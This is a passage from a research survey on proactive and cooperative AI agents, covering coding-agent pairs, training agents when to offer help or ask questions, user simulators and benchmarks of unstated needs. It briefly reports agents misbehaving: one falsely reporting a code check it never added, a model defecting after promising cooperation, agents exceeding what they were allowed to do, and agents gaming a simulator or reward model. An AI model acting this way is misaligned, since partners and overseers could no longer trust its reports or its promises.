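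Matching matters less when more than one reply would work. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game, so that two of the three choices fit any move by the partner. They also raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random. Mismatched pairs then scored between 35 and 66, and matched pairs between 47 and 74. One matched pair did worse than several mismatched ones. Because both changes were made at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. Many real tasks have several acceptable next steps, so a mismatch in order will probably cause most trouble at bottlenecks such as a doorway or a single pot.

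### Messages that take time

The two people would also get past each other if one of them said "I'll stay on this side". Neither would then have to model the other's reasoning, provided the message arrived in time and the speaker kept to it.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, tested agents that exchange messages in simulated homes, where sending a message takes time that an agent could have spent carrying things. Their agent, CoELA, has five modules. One turns camera images into a map of rooms and objects. A memory module stores this map, the task's progress, past actions and messages, and what the agent knows about its partner. A communication module uses a language model to draft the best message for the situation. The planning module, also a language model, then decides whether to send the draft or do something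 else, such as search another room. An execution module turns the decision into movements.

Drafting a message before deciding whether to send it lets the planner judge its specific content. For example, the planner can decide that telling a partner the kitchen is empty is not worth the delay.

In one set of tasks, agents did chores such as putting plates on a dinner table. A conventional planning program took 111 steps alone, 75 with a copy of itself, and 59 with CoELA, which used GPT-4. Two CoELA agents took 57. Zhang, Du and colleagues did these experiments in 2023 and ran CoELA only once per task because of the expense.

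Switching off messages between two AI agents did not significantly reduce their performance. The agents used messages to share discoveries and divide up rooms, but the benefit apparently did not outweigh the time spent communicating. Some messages were useless. In one case, CoELA saw its partner holding a container and an object, and told it to put the object inside while the partner was already doing so. CoELA planned in whole skills, so it could not reason about a half-finished action.

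Messages were more useful with people. Eight participants did the same chores with different partners, and they needed more steps when CoELA could not communicate. They also trusted it less, rating it 4.7 out of 7, compared with 6.3 when it could. Each participant gave several ratings, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests. Messages may help more with people because people reply with useful information and change their plans. In one trial, the person reported progress and proposed how to divide the rooms, and CoELA agreed and described what it would do next.

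### Starting and answering a collaboration

One agent could do those chores alone, given enough time. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes cooperation necessary by dividing a kitchen between two agents. One has the ingredients and chopping board, and the other has the pot, oven and serving point. Only a counter connects the two halves, and only one agent knows the recipe. The 30 tasks have six levels of difficulty, which depend on how many actions one agent has to do for the other.

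The benchmark scores two abilities separately. An agent starts a collaboration by requesting specific actions, such as fetching an apple and putting it on the counter. Its partner answers by acting. To judge both, Sun and colleagues wrote out every efficient sequence of actions for each task and compared an agent's actions with the closest one:

score = (1 + β²)D / (m + β²n)

Here D is the number of steps of the reference sequence the agent has completed in order, m is the length of that sequence, n is the number of actions taken so far, and β is 0.95. An agent that has completed the first four steps of an eight-step sequence without any wasted actions scores 0.66. A correct next action raises the score to 0.76, and a useless one lowers it to 0.61. A request counts as correct if carrying it out would raise the partner's score, and a response counts as correct if it does raise the score.

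GPT-4o, the best of ten models from 2024 and earlier, completed 94% of the easiest tasks, 68% at level 3, 34% at level 4 and at most 4% at the two hardest levels. Ten human participants were nearly perfect at every level. Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at answering requests than making them. Correct responses also tended to depend on correct requests, so Sun and colleagues identify starting the collaboration as the main bottleneck.

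The models usually made the first request correctly but did worse on each later one. Rewriting the recipe so that each line corresponded to one action helped, but their performance still declined with each request. When the researchers moved a later action to the start, the models performed it much better, so the difficulty seems to come from keeping track of a long task rather than from any particular request.

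The benchmark tests whether an agent recognises that it needs help, not whether it offers help unasked. An assistant without the recipe has little basis for anticipating anything. The score also penalises early help, since an agent that fetches a plate before its turn gains nothing unless one of the reference sequences puts the plate first.

### Pairs of coding agents

In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents receive different features to add to the same software project. Each works on its own copy and can send messages to the other. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. The features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks their reference solutions change overlapping code.

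Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that implemented both features. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Messages reduced merge conflicts, in which both agents change the same lines, but did not significantly improve success. They took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, conflicts occurred in 29% of runs, compared with 52% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names, and asked fewer questions relative to the plans they announced. Khatua and colleagues suggest the questions were a symptom of problems that had already begun.

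They explain the lack of overall improvement by noting that two agents can agree to edit different lines and still write code that does not fit together. In one case, the agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

In the conference version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. The best models also failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone, so a lack of coding skill does not explain those failures. Single-agent ability does affect whether a team is worthwhile, though, as *TeamBench* (2026) found that teams helped when single agents struggled and hurt when single agents did well.

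The CooperBench agents know they have a teammate. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study agents whose users made unrelated requests and may not know about each other. For example, one user wants a list sorted without regard to case, and another wants an option to sort it in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line. Each version works alone, but the project needs a line that does both.

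The researchers call such requests contradictory, although a joint solution always exists. In complementary tasks, the agents write separate pieces that must fit together, such as a function and the code that uses its output. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) |
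| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) |
| Two agents, aware but unable to communicate | 26% (1.14) | 60% (1.21) |
| Free messages in a shared file | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) |
| Announcing each change in a shared file | 22% (1.63) | 71% (1.43) |
| Announcing each change through inboxes | 32% (2.23) | 77% (1.39) |
| Messages, and each agent knows both requests | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) |
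| Second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) |

*Success rate, with token use relative to a single agent in brackets, from Mediratta and colleagues.*

Agents that exchange messages do modestly better but cost more to run. There were so few tasks that most of the gains for Opus 4.8 could be due to chance, but six combinations of open-weight models and coding software showed the same pattern. On contradictory tasks, these combinations averaged 19% without messages and 24% to 27% with them. When agents knew only that another agent existed, the average stayed at 19%.

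The agents did nearly as well as a single agent once each knew what the other's user wanted. This is probably the most useful result for a proactive teammate, which tries to infer what others want when nobody tells it. But the prompt in this setup also told the agents to solve both problems together, so the improvement does not come from information alone. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew.

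Any agent could have sent its own request to the other at the start. The agents discussed the right part of the code in 88% of contradictory and 76% of complementary conversations. Timing was the larger problem. Recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. This is partly because agents had to check a file or inbox. CooperBench inserted each message into the recipient's next prompt, but its agents still failed to use what they received.

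Letting one agent finish before the other starts works well because the second agent can see the code, but Mediratta and colleagues point out that this does not scale to hundreds of developers. When the second agent could also see a history of who had changed what, it overwrote the first agent's work in 30% of hand-offs, compared with 15% without the history. In the transcripts, it appeared to judge the earlier edits against its own request and mistake them for failed attempts at that task. Without the history, it sometimes treated the same code as an existing part of the project and built on it.

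Better software around the models may reduce the gap. *Relic* (2026) reports that two agents using its framework succeeded at 79% of CooperBench pairs, excluding broken ones, compared with 59% for the best published pair of agents without a leader. In a second comparison, with Claude Opus 4.6 in every setup, a single agent solved 26 of 47 tasks, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a Relic pair solved 28. These are the developers' own results, and the second comparison is small, but they suggest that pairs can score higher without better models.

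### Whether agents do what they announce

Researchers read 50 failed CooperBench runs by hand. The most common cause of failure (42%) was that one agent had clearly announced its work and the other proceeded as if that work would not happen. The second agent did not need to infer its partner's intention, because the partner had stated it. This resembles the failure of the rock-paper-scissors models, which could predict that an opponent would play rock but still did not play paper.

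Another 32% of failures involved commitments. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the report and could not see the agent's copy of the code to verify it. This category also includes agreements too vague to verify, so 32% is not the rate at which agents break promises. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in conversation, such as a direct question that the partner never answered.

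Opus 4.8 seems to have had a different problem. Mediratta and colleagues found that its agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of contradictory conversations and 74% of complementary ones, and often tried to keep to it. Some still failed because they had also changed import order or quotation mark style, which caused merge conflicts. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code, even though they could message each other.

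These coding agents had nothing to gain by breaking their word, but the agents in *From Apology to Action* (2026) play a game in which they can gain by cheating a cooperative partner. Gemini announced that it would cooperate in the next round and did so, while Claude proposed cooperating in one game and then defected against a partner who kept to the plan. These are selected exchanges, so they show that agents sometimes act as their messages said they would and sometimes don't, but not how often each happens.

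Keeping a promise also requires knowing when it no longer applies. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in group chats, where only the person who received a promise should be able to cancel it. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as an offer to check on something later when it will no longer be running.

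Khatua and colleagues recommend promises that a partner can check, such as the exact name and inputs of a function, or a range of lines that only one agent will edit. *AECP* (2026) proposes recording commitments and automatically checking the finished code against them. Assigning an owner to the disputed code may also help. When Opus 4.8 agents knew both requests, they named an owner in 85% of contradictory conversations. The runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those without one, although agents may have agreed on an owner more readily in easier tasks.

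## Training agents to offer, ask or stay silent

Most of the improvements so far came from changing the prompts and software around a language model. Training changes the model itself, but the usual kind gives it little practice in deciding whether to speak. A user writes a message, the model replies, and a rater or another model scores the reply. Every example calls for a reply, so silence is never an option. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem. Because the score covers only the next reply, a full answer to a vague request tends to score higher than a question that would lead to a better answer later.

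*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o-mini on descriptions of what people were doing on their computers, with instructions to help only when necessary. The model offered help at about 99% of events, and only 35% of those offers counted as acceptable.

### Learning from accepted offers

Lu and colleagues tried to remove this habit through training. A monitoring program recorded keyboard and mouse input, clipboard contents and web pages, and a language model turned the records into short descriptions of events, such as the user switching to a code editor but doing nothing there. They used 233 of these events as the test.

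Training the agent required many events, so GPT-4o simulated them. It invented jobs in coding, writing and daily life, along with the software and files for each job. It then played a user doing the job while an agent watched and offered help. If the simulated user accepted an offer, the agent carried it out in the simulation, which produced further events. This process produced 6,790 training events.

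The simulation also needed a way to predict which offers a person would accept. Lu and colleagues had nine language models propose help for each event and kept five of the proposals. Three people then accepted or rejected each one, or rejected all five because the event called for no help, and the majority verdict became the label. The researchers used 1,640 of these labelled cases to train a reward model, which predicts the human verdict. Its predictions matched the human verdict on 110 of 120 further cases.

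A model not trained to judge these cases would have been a poor substitute. The published figures imply that GPT-4o approved 119 of the same 120 cases, including every unneeded offer and nearly every silence when someone needed help. An agent trained on such judgments would learn little about when to offer help and when to stay silent.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, on the simulated events and used the reward model to judge their offers in the test.

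### What the 66.47% measures

The best fine-tuned model reached an F1 score of 66.47%. The calculation starts from four possible outcomes:

- a correct offer, which the user accepts
- a wrong offer, which the user rejects
- a correct silence, when the agent proposes nothing and the user needs nothing
- a missed need, when the agent proposes nothing and the user needs help

Precision P is the share of offers that are correct. Recall R is the number of correct offers divided by the total of correct offers and missed needs. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). The fine-tuned Qwen2 had a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.78%, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.4978/1.4978 = 0.6647.

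Correct silences appear nowhere in this formula. They count only towards accuracy, the share of all events that the agent handled correctly.

| Model | Events with an offer | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 30% | 37.3% | 27.5% | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 48.2% | 98.1% | 49.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 99% | 44.0% | 98.0% | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | 98% | 49.8% | 100% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
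| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 93% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 52.9% | 66.3% |

*From Lu and colleagues. The share of events with an offer is calculated from their other figures.*

The percentages are consistent with 227 scored events. If so, the fine-tuned Qwen2 stayed silent at four events, correctly each time. Before fine-tuning, it stayed silent at two, wrongly both times. Training therefore improved what the model offered (acceptable offers rose from 99 to 111) much more than its judgement of whether to offer anything. If it had made unwanted offers at those four events instead of staying silent, its F1 would still have been 65.7%.

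Claude 3 Sonnet kept silent at 160 events and was right to do so at 94 of them. It was more accurate than the fine-tuned Qwen2, but its F1 was less than half as high. Neither model would make a good assistant, since Claude misses most needs and Qwen2 interrupts almost constantly, but F1 heavily penalises only the missed needs. When Lu and colleagues let GPT-4o revise its offers after feedback from the reward model, it also kept silent more often. Its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 57.6%, while its F1 fell from 64.6% to 56.0%.

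The labels can also treat silence as correct when someone needed help. An event is labeled as needing help only if people accepted one of the proposals they saw, so a need that none of the nine models thought of can be labeled as no need. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) raises the related objection that an agent that looks only at current activity will miss an older problem, such as a deadline that passed last week.

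Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *HALO* that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record why someone refused help. In their test of newer models, 61% of the rejected responses either came too early or went beyond what the agent was allowed to do. Researchers now mostly use new tests with different scores, so it is hard to tell by how much a current model would beat 66.47%.

### Learning when an action is useful

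Another problem with labelling a single moment is that several may be equally good. If an assistant could usefully open a refund form at any of four points in a conversation, training it to copy one of them penalises it for choosing any of the others. *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains with the whole window of suitable moments.

The agent follows a conversation, such as one between a loan officer and a client, and after each turn lists software actions it would prepare or start. An action's window consists of the turns at which it was ready. To find the windows, a language model reads the whole conversation, including what comes later, and marks which actions would have helped at each turn and whether enough was known to start them.

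The timing score is the share of the agent's predicted actions that come no later than the end of the window. If a refund form is ready from turn 6 to turn 9, any prediction up to turn 9 counts, even one at turn 2, because the formula checks only that the window has not ended. A separate score, the faulty trigger rate, is the share of actions the agent marked as ready that the reference windows do not cover.

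For each turn, the model generates several candidate lists of actions, and reinforcement learning favours those that earn more reward. In the version with the best timing on customer-support conversations, the reward at training step u is

R(u) = (1 − λ(u)) × match + λ(u) × judge

"Match" measures how well the actions and their details agree with the reference, and "judge" is a language model's score for proactive behaviour against a written rubric. The weight λ rises from 0 to 0.3, so the model first learns mainly which actions to choose, and then training gives more weight to timing. A second version uses only the judge's score.

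| | Support: timing | Support: faulty triggers | Loans: timing | Loans: faulty triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained model for timing | 0.227 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.012 |
| ProActor, combined reward | 0.252 | 0.109 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| ProActor, judge only | 0.235 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.036 |

*From Ding and colleagues. Higher timing scores and lower faulty trigger rates are better. The best untrained model was Claude Sonnet 4 in both cases, with different prompts.*

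The combined reward gave the best timing in customer support, but its lead of 0.025 is smaller than the spread between saved versions of the trained model (0.027). Reinforcement learning with this reward improved the model's timing by 44% but nearly tripled its faulty triggers, so much of the gain may come from acting sooner in general. When Ding and colleagues raised the final value of λ in the loan conversations, timing improved faster during training, but faulty triggers also rose faster and the model matched the reference less closely.

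On the loan conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no training for the task, had the best overall balance of timing and correct actions. ProActor's best version came fourth, though it is a compressed 14-billion-parameter model and was compared with much larger ones. In customer support, ProActor did far better overall than a version of the same base model trained to copy the reference actions, which supports the case for rewarding actions that fall within a window of time.

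The experiment measures only proposals, so it doesn't show the effects of acting on a wrong guess, such as submitting a loan application by mistake. Ding and colleagues recommend that an agent get explicit consent before taking any action that a person cannot reverse.

### Questions that pay off later

A model can also learn to ask questions. As the theory section showed, a question's value depends on what the answer changes, and sometimes the answer only matters later. Suppose someone avoids crowded events but has never told their assistant. If the assistant doesn't ask about this while helping with a related task, it may later accept an invitation to a crowded event while the person is offline.

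*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 invented users who had 284 hidden preferences between them. An assistant first helped each user with everyday tasks and could ask questions along the way. It then handled new tasks alone, each depending on one hidden preference. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, got 15% to 24% of these later tasks right. When told the relevant preference, they got 83% to 97% right.

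Prompting recovered at most 15.5% of that difference. Most models still asked almost nothing when told they could ask about lasting preferences. When told to ask one such question per session, seven of the eight did so, but only 6% to 10% of their questions uncovered a hidden preference. They applied 70% to 87% of the preferences they learned, so the main difficulty was choosing what to ask.

The test is harsh in one respect: Wu, Zou and colleagues kept only preferences that contradict what a sensible assistant would do by default, and they counted a reasonable question about anything else as a miss. They tested prompts rather than training, so a trained model might do better. But training would not bring that improvement if the reward covered only the current task.

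*CollabLLM* extends the reward a little further, to later turns of the same conversation. For a possible reply m, the training program continues the conversation several times with a simulated user, then averages the scores of the results:

value of m = average of R(conversation so far + m + later turns)

The score R is task success plus a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user and is given the goal. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

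In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code, but the code also removes common words, which the user didn't want. The other reply asks which options the user prefers. A judge that rates each reply on its own rates the code higher. A score based only on completing the task gives both replies zero, because the first reply's code is wrong and the second contains no code. After two simulated turns, the question scores much higher, because the user's answer leads to the right code.

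Wu, Galley and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the same model prompted to ask questions. With their preferred training method, the share of working programs rose from 11% to 13%, and the share of difficult mathematics problems answered correctly rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

Training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. In a study with 201 people writing short documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the untrained model and the work took 10.4% less time, though some people complained of having to repeat information.

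### Putting a price on each question

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, charge the agent for tiresome questions. They start with a precise task, such as a software bug report, and have a language model rewrite it vaguely. GPT-5-nano plays a user who knows the precise version, and it sorts the agent's questions by the effort of answering them:

- Low effort means that the answer is in the precise version. The agent earns 0.05 if all its questions are like this.
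- Medium effort means that the user thinks about the question and then can't answer it. Each such question loses 0.1.
- High effort means that the user would have to do extra work, such as reading through the code. Each such question loses 0.5.

The agent also earns a reward for completing the task, and gains or loses a little depending on whether it respects the user's preferences about interaction, such as wanting all questions at the start. In effect, Sun, Zhou and colleagues replace k, the single value for the loss from asking in the earlier formula, with penalties that depend on the question. When a completed task is worth about 1, a high-effort question increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by about 50 percentage points. However, the training formula limits each session's total reward to between 0 and 1, so bad questions don't lower the reward any further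 in a session that has already failed.

The researchers trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the functions in a program that need changing. Training raised its task score on vague requests from 38.6 to 56.3, about level with GPT-5, and the share of sessions that required only low effort from the user rose from 44% to 76%. A version trained without the penalties for asking questions scored nearly as well (53.4), but only 38% of its sessions were low-effort, and it asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer. The model trained with the penalties asked a question in every vague task and in few of the precise ones. *CollabLLM*'s model was worse at distinguishing between the two.

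Part of the benefit carried over to complete bug fixes. Success rose from 29% to about 36% with vague reports but fell from 56% to 53% with precise ones.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the agents. The participants gave the trained model an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained one and 3.79 for GPT-5, and said it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions. The trained and untrained models solved almost the same share of problems (71% and 70%), so the higher score probably reflects better interaction. But the trained model asked participants more high-effort questions than the untrained one, even though its training had heavily penalised such questions. The researchers attribute this partly to simulated users estimating effort differently from real people.

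### Agents that learn to please a simulator

An agent trained with a simulated user learns to do whatever earns reward from the simulator, which may not be what people want. A model told to play a user tends to be cooperative and write clear, well-organised messages, while real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the simulated user matters by training copies of one small assistant with the same judges and method but different simulated users. One simulator was a model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real user messages to chatbots. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

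The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned more reward from that model as training went on. With people, it won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. On a set of real user tasks judged by other models, giving the role-playing model a personality helped. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator also helped, but using a larger role-playing model had no clear benefit.

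This is direct evidence that an agent can learn to do better with a simulator without becoming more useful to people, but it concerns ordinary conversation rather than unrequested help. The role-playing simulator did the most relative harm in open-ended work such as creative writing, and made no clear difference in mathematics or coding, where an answer is mostly right or wrong. *CollabLLM* and the bug-fixing agent were both trained with role-playing models, but part of their reward came from checking the result, and people preferred both to their untrained versions. The most doubtful parts of the reward are those that depend on a simulator's judgment, such as how engaging a conversation is or how tiresome a question is.

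The usual checks on a simulator don't settle this. Sun, Zhou and colleagues tested their agent with four other simulated users and got broadly similar scores, but all the simulated users were language models playing a role. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with one role-playing model did much worse with the simulator based on real messages. *ProPerSim* (2025), which trains a home assistant on a simulated user's feedback, had people confirm that the simulated daily activities looked realistic. The simulated user could still be far more patient with interruptions than a real resident.

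Acceptance labels have a similar weakness, even though they come from people. The labellers for Lu and colleagues read descriptions of someone's activity and judged whether the help offered was worthwhile. Their labels may not reflect how an offer feels to someone who is interrupted while writing, or who has already had several that morning. Lu and colleagues also used the reward model trained on these labels to evaluate their agents, so an agent that exploited the model's errors would have scored higher. To test for these problems, researchers would need to offer the same help to people at work and compare their reactions with the labels.

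### Leaving people more options

All these methods reward an agent for matching what a person wants, or what a simulator assumes the person wants. An alternative is to reward it for empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. In a situation s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the person's action, S′ is the resulting situation, and I is their mutual information, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about.

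Suppose a cluttered kitchen lets a cook reach only the plates or the onions. With two possible results, the cook's empowerment is 1 bit. If a helper clears the counter so that the cook can also reach the sink and the serving point, empowerment rises to 2 bits. If the helper takes the last plate, leaving only the onions, empowerment falls to 0. The helper can work out that clearing the counter is better without knowing what the cook wants to do.

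Real situations have too many possible futures to count. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues trained a network to recognise which later situations follow from a person's actions, and used it to estimate the person's influence. They tested the assistant with simulated partners in a grid world and in Overcooked, where it did better than an earlier empowerment method.

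*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), by several of the same researchers, applies the idea to an assistant that completes code. The assistant is trained on existing programs and doesn't need labels showing which suggestions programmers accepted. A language model estimates how predictable the upcoming code is, and the assistant learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a small study, programmers preferred it to an assistant fine-tuned in the usual way. It made fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a larger share of them.

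This gives the assistant a reason to stop that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but predictability is only a rough sign of what a person would be happy to leave to it. A line of code may be easy to predict because programmers often make the same mistake there. Empowerment also counts every option equally, so opening a cupboard of unused pans adds as much as putting the plates within reach. And a person may prefer a finished task to more options, as when a cook wants the soup served so they can go home.

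## Benchmarks of needs that nobody has stated

Most agent benchmarks check whether an agent carried out an instruction. A test of proactive help has no instruction, so its designers have to put evidence of a need where the agent can find it. They also have to include moments when the right response is to do nothing. Otherwise an agent that constantly offers help loses no points, which is nearly what happened with the F1 score that Lu and colleagues used for their trained agents. The scoring also has to allow for timing and scope. A reminder to buy something may be equally useful on Monday and Tuesday but useless on Friday, and an agent that should send the reminder may not be authorized to make the purchase.

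### Finding a problem among eighty documents

*Beyond Reactivity*, from October 2025, introduced PROBE, a set of 1,000 invented office situations. For each one, GPT-4.1 invented a workplace around a real LinkedIn profile, with colleagues, recurring problems and about 25 actions that an assistant could take. The model also wrote about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents. A few of these together reveal one obstacle, such as missing client documentation. Only one action counts as correct, and it must have the right recipient and urgency. For the missing documentation, it might be a reminder to the employee responsible, and reporting the employee to management would score nothing.

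The benchmark scores three stages separately:

- For search, it compares the documents the agent selects with those that contain the evidence, using F1.
- For identification, a model judge gives 1 point if every detail of the problem is right, 0.5 if only the essential ones are, and 0 otherwise.
- For action, the agent scores 0 if it chooses the wrong action or leaves out critical details, 0.5 if it supplies most of them, and 1 if it supplies them all.

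| Model | Search | Identification | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

*Average scores in PROBE, from *Beyond Reactivity*.*

The paper describes the best result as 40% success. Because the action score gives half marks, a score of 0.40 could mean that 40% of problems were fully solved, that 80% were half solved, or some mix of the two. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

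The scores for each stage are more informative than the total. GPT-4.1-mini identified problems about as well as GPT-5 but did half as well at acting on them. It also selected far fewer of the documents that contained the evidence, and the ones it missed may have held details it needed. When the stronger models identified a problem correctly but failed to resolve it, they had chosen the wrong action only about a tenth of the time. More often, they chose the right action but omitted a critical detail or got it wrong. This is a milder version of the gap between predicting a partner's behavior and adapting to it.

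Most identification errors included the wrong root cause, and about half or more included the wrong person. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04 because it described problems in terms too general for an assistant to determine whom to email.

The models in the table received all the documents in their prompts. The researchers also tested three common agent designs that had to search for documents with database queries and a search tool. These agents ran on GPT-5-mini, which had scored close to GPT-5 when given all the documents. None of the three designs scored above 0.11 for action. A search query requires some idea of what to look for, and the agents had not yet identified the problem.

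Three people worked on shortened versions of the task, with the irrelevant documents removed and the rest summarised. They averaged 0.71 for identification and 0.67 for action, although one scored only 0.46 for identification. This suggests the problems are reasonably well defined. It doesn't show how people would compare with the models, because the people and the models read different material.

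Every PROBE situation contains a problem to solve, so the benchmark cannot penalise an agent for acting when it should have done nothing. The paper acknowledges that deciding when to act remains unsolved.

### Needs recorded from real computer use

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes its evidence of what people need from their behaviour, rather than from scenarios in which a writer decides what a fictional person needs. Volunteers let a program capture their screens once a second during more than 500 hours of ordinary work. The program started a new event whenever someone switched applications, which produced 28,528 events. In about a quarter of them, the person was using a chatbot or another AI assistant.

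Tang and colleagues counted the moments when people turned to an AI assistant as the needs. A model had to predict from the preceding five minutes of activity whether the person was about to turn to an assistant and, if so, what for. The test also included moments when nobody did, chosen to resemble the moments of need because it is easy to predict that someone who has left the computer doesn't want help.

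Without any training for the task, GPT-4o-mini caught 96% of the needs, but only 53% of its offers were right. The published figures imply that the test had equal numbers of needs and moments when no help was needed, and that the model would have interrupted at 86% of the latter. Its F1 was 68.1%, while an agent that always offered help would have scored 66.7%. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, caught 81% of needs and would have interrupted at 52% of the moments when no help was needed.

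In the recordings, only a quarter of events involved an AI assistant. If a quarter of moments called for help and the error rates stayed the same, about one in three of DeepSeek-V3.2's offers would be right. The true figure could be higher because the test deliberately used difficult examples of moments when no help was needed.

Asking two small models to reason before answering had opposite effects on the share of needs they caught. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 86% to 99% by offering help almost every time, while Qwen3-VL 8B fell from 94% to 17%. Tang and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it focused on problems that might come up later instead of what the person needed now.

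The recordings also show a pattern that invented data lacks. People use AI assistants in bursts, with several requests close together and then a long gap. A standard measure of this is

B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Requests at regular intervals give −1, and requests at random moments with a constant average rate give about 0. The volunteers' requests gave 0.787, which means that the standard deviation was more than eight times the average gap. Tang and colleagues then gave a language model the same candidate moments and let it decide when a person would ask for help. Its choices gave 0.166, or a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the average. An assistant trained on such choices could learn to spread its offers too evenly, interrupting people during long quiet periods and missing the busy ones.

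To test whether real data helps, the researchers trained the two small models on 741 examples, either real or invented by a language model. Llama's accuracy rose from 57% to 62% with invented examples and to 74% with real ones. Qwen's rose from 52% to 55% and 64%, respectively. Some of the real examples' advantage is to be expected, because the test came from the same recordings and the participants were mostly students. Testing the models on office workers would be harder.

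Recognising what kind of help people wanted was harder. Given only recent activity, no untrained model got the general category right more than about 38% of the time. In a separate comparison, giving untrained models an organised record of the person's past habits raised accuracy from 31% to 40%. Training Llama on real data raised its accuracy to 42%.

Using behaviour as the label avoids guessing what people need, but someone who opens a chatbot may not have wanted an unrequested offer, because they may prefer to choose the moment and phrase the question themselves. A person who would have welcomed a warning about a missed deadline, but didn't know to ask, is counted as not needing help. The benchmark also doesn't measure scope, since the model never carries out an action.

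### Ten days with a simulated user

In September 2026, Oh and colleagues released Proactivity-Gym, where an agent manages a simulated person's affairs for seven to ten simulated days. The agent's actions change what happens next, which a test of a single prediction can't show. For example, a delivery problem can arise only if the agent has placed an order.

In one of the ten scenarios, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent can learn from the records that the monitor fits Jordan's desk but needs a £10 cable to connect to the laptop. An agent that only confirms the price answers the question but fails to mention the cable Jordan needs.

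What the agent may do without asking depends on which of three personas Jordan has. The Reviewer wants to approve every action first, including saving a purchase plan. The Planner lets the agent save the plan but not buy anything. The Operator also lets it make the £160 purchase. When the agent asks for permission, fixed rules determine the decision and a language model only words the reply, so the agent can't persuade the simulated user to approve.

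The next morning, Jordan has 20 minutes on the phone, which is not enough for both a 10-minute review of the purchase and a 20-minute discussion of the warranty. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add warranty cover within 30 days. The agent should deal with the purchase now and say that the warranty can wait.

Oh and colleagues scored four things:

- Task capability, from 0 to 100, combines automatic checks with a model judge's view of whether the work was correct and complete.
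- Scheduling is the share of runs in which the agent attended to the urgent task and explicitly postponed the other.
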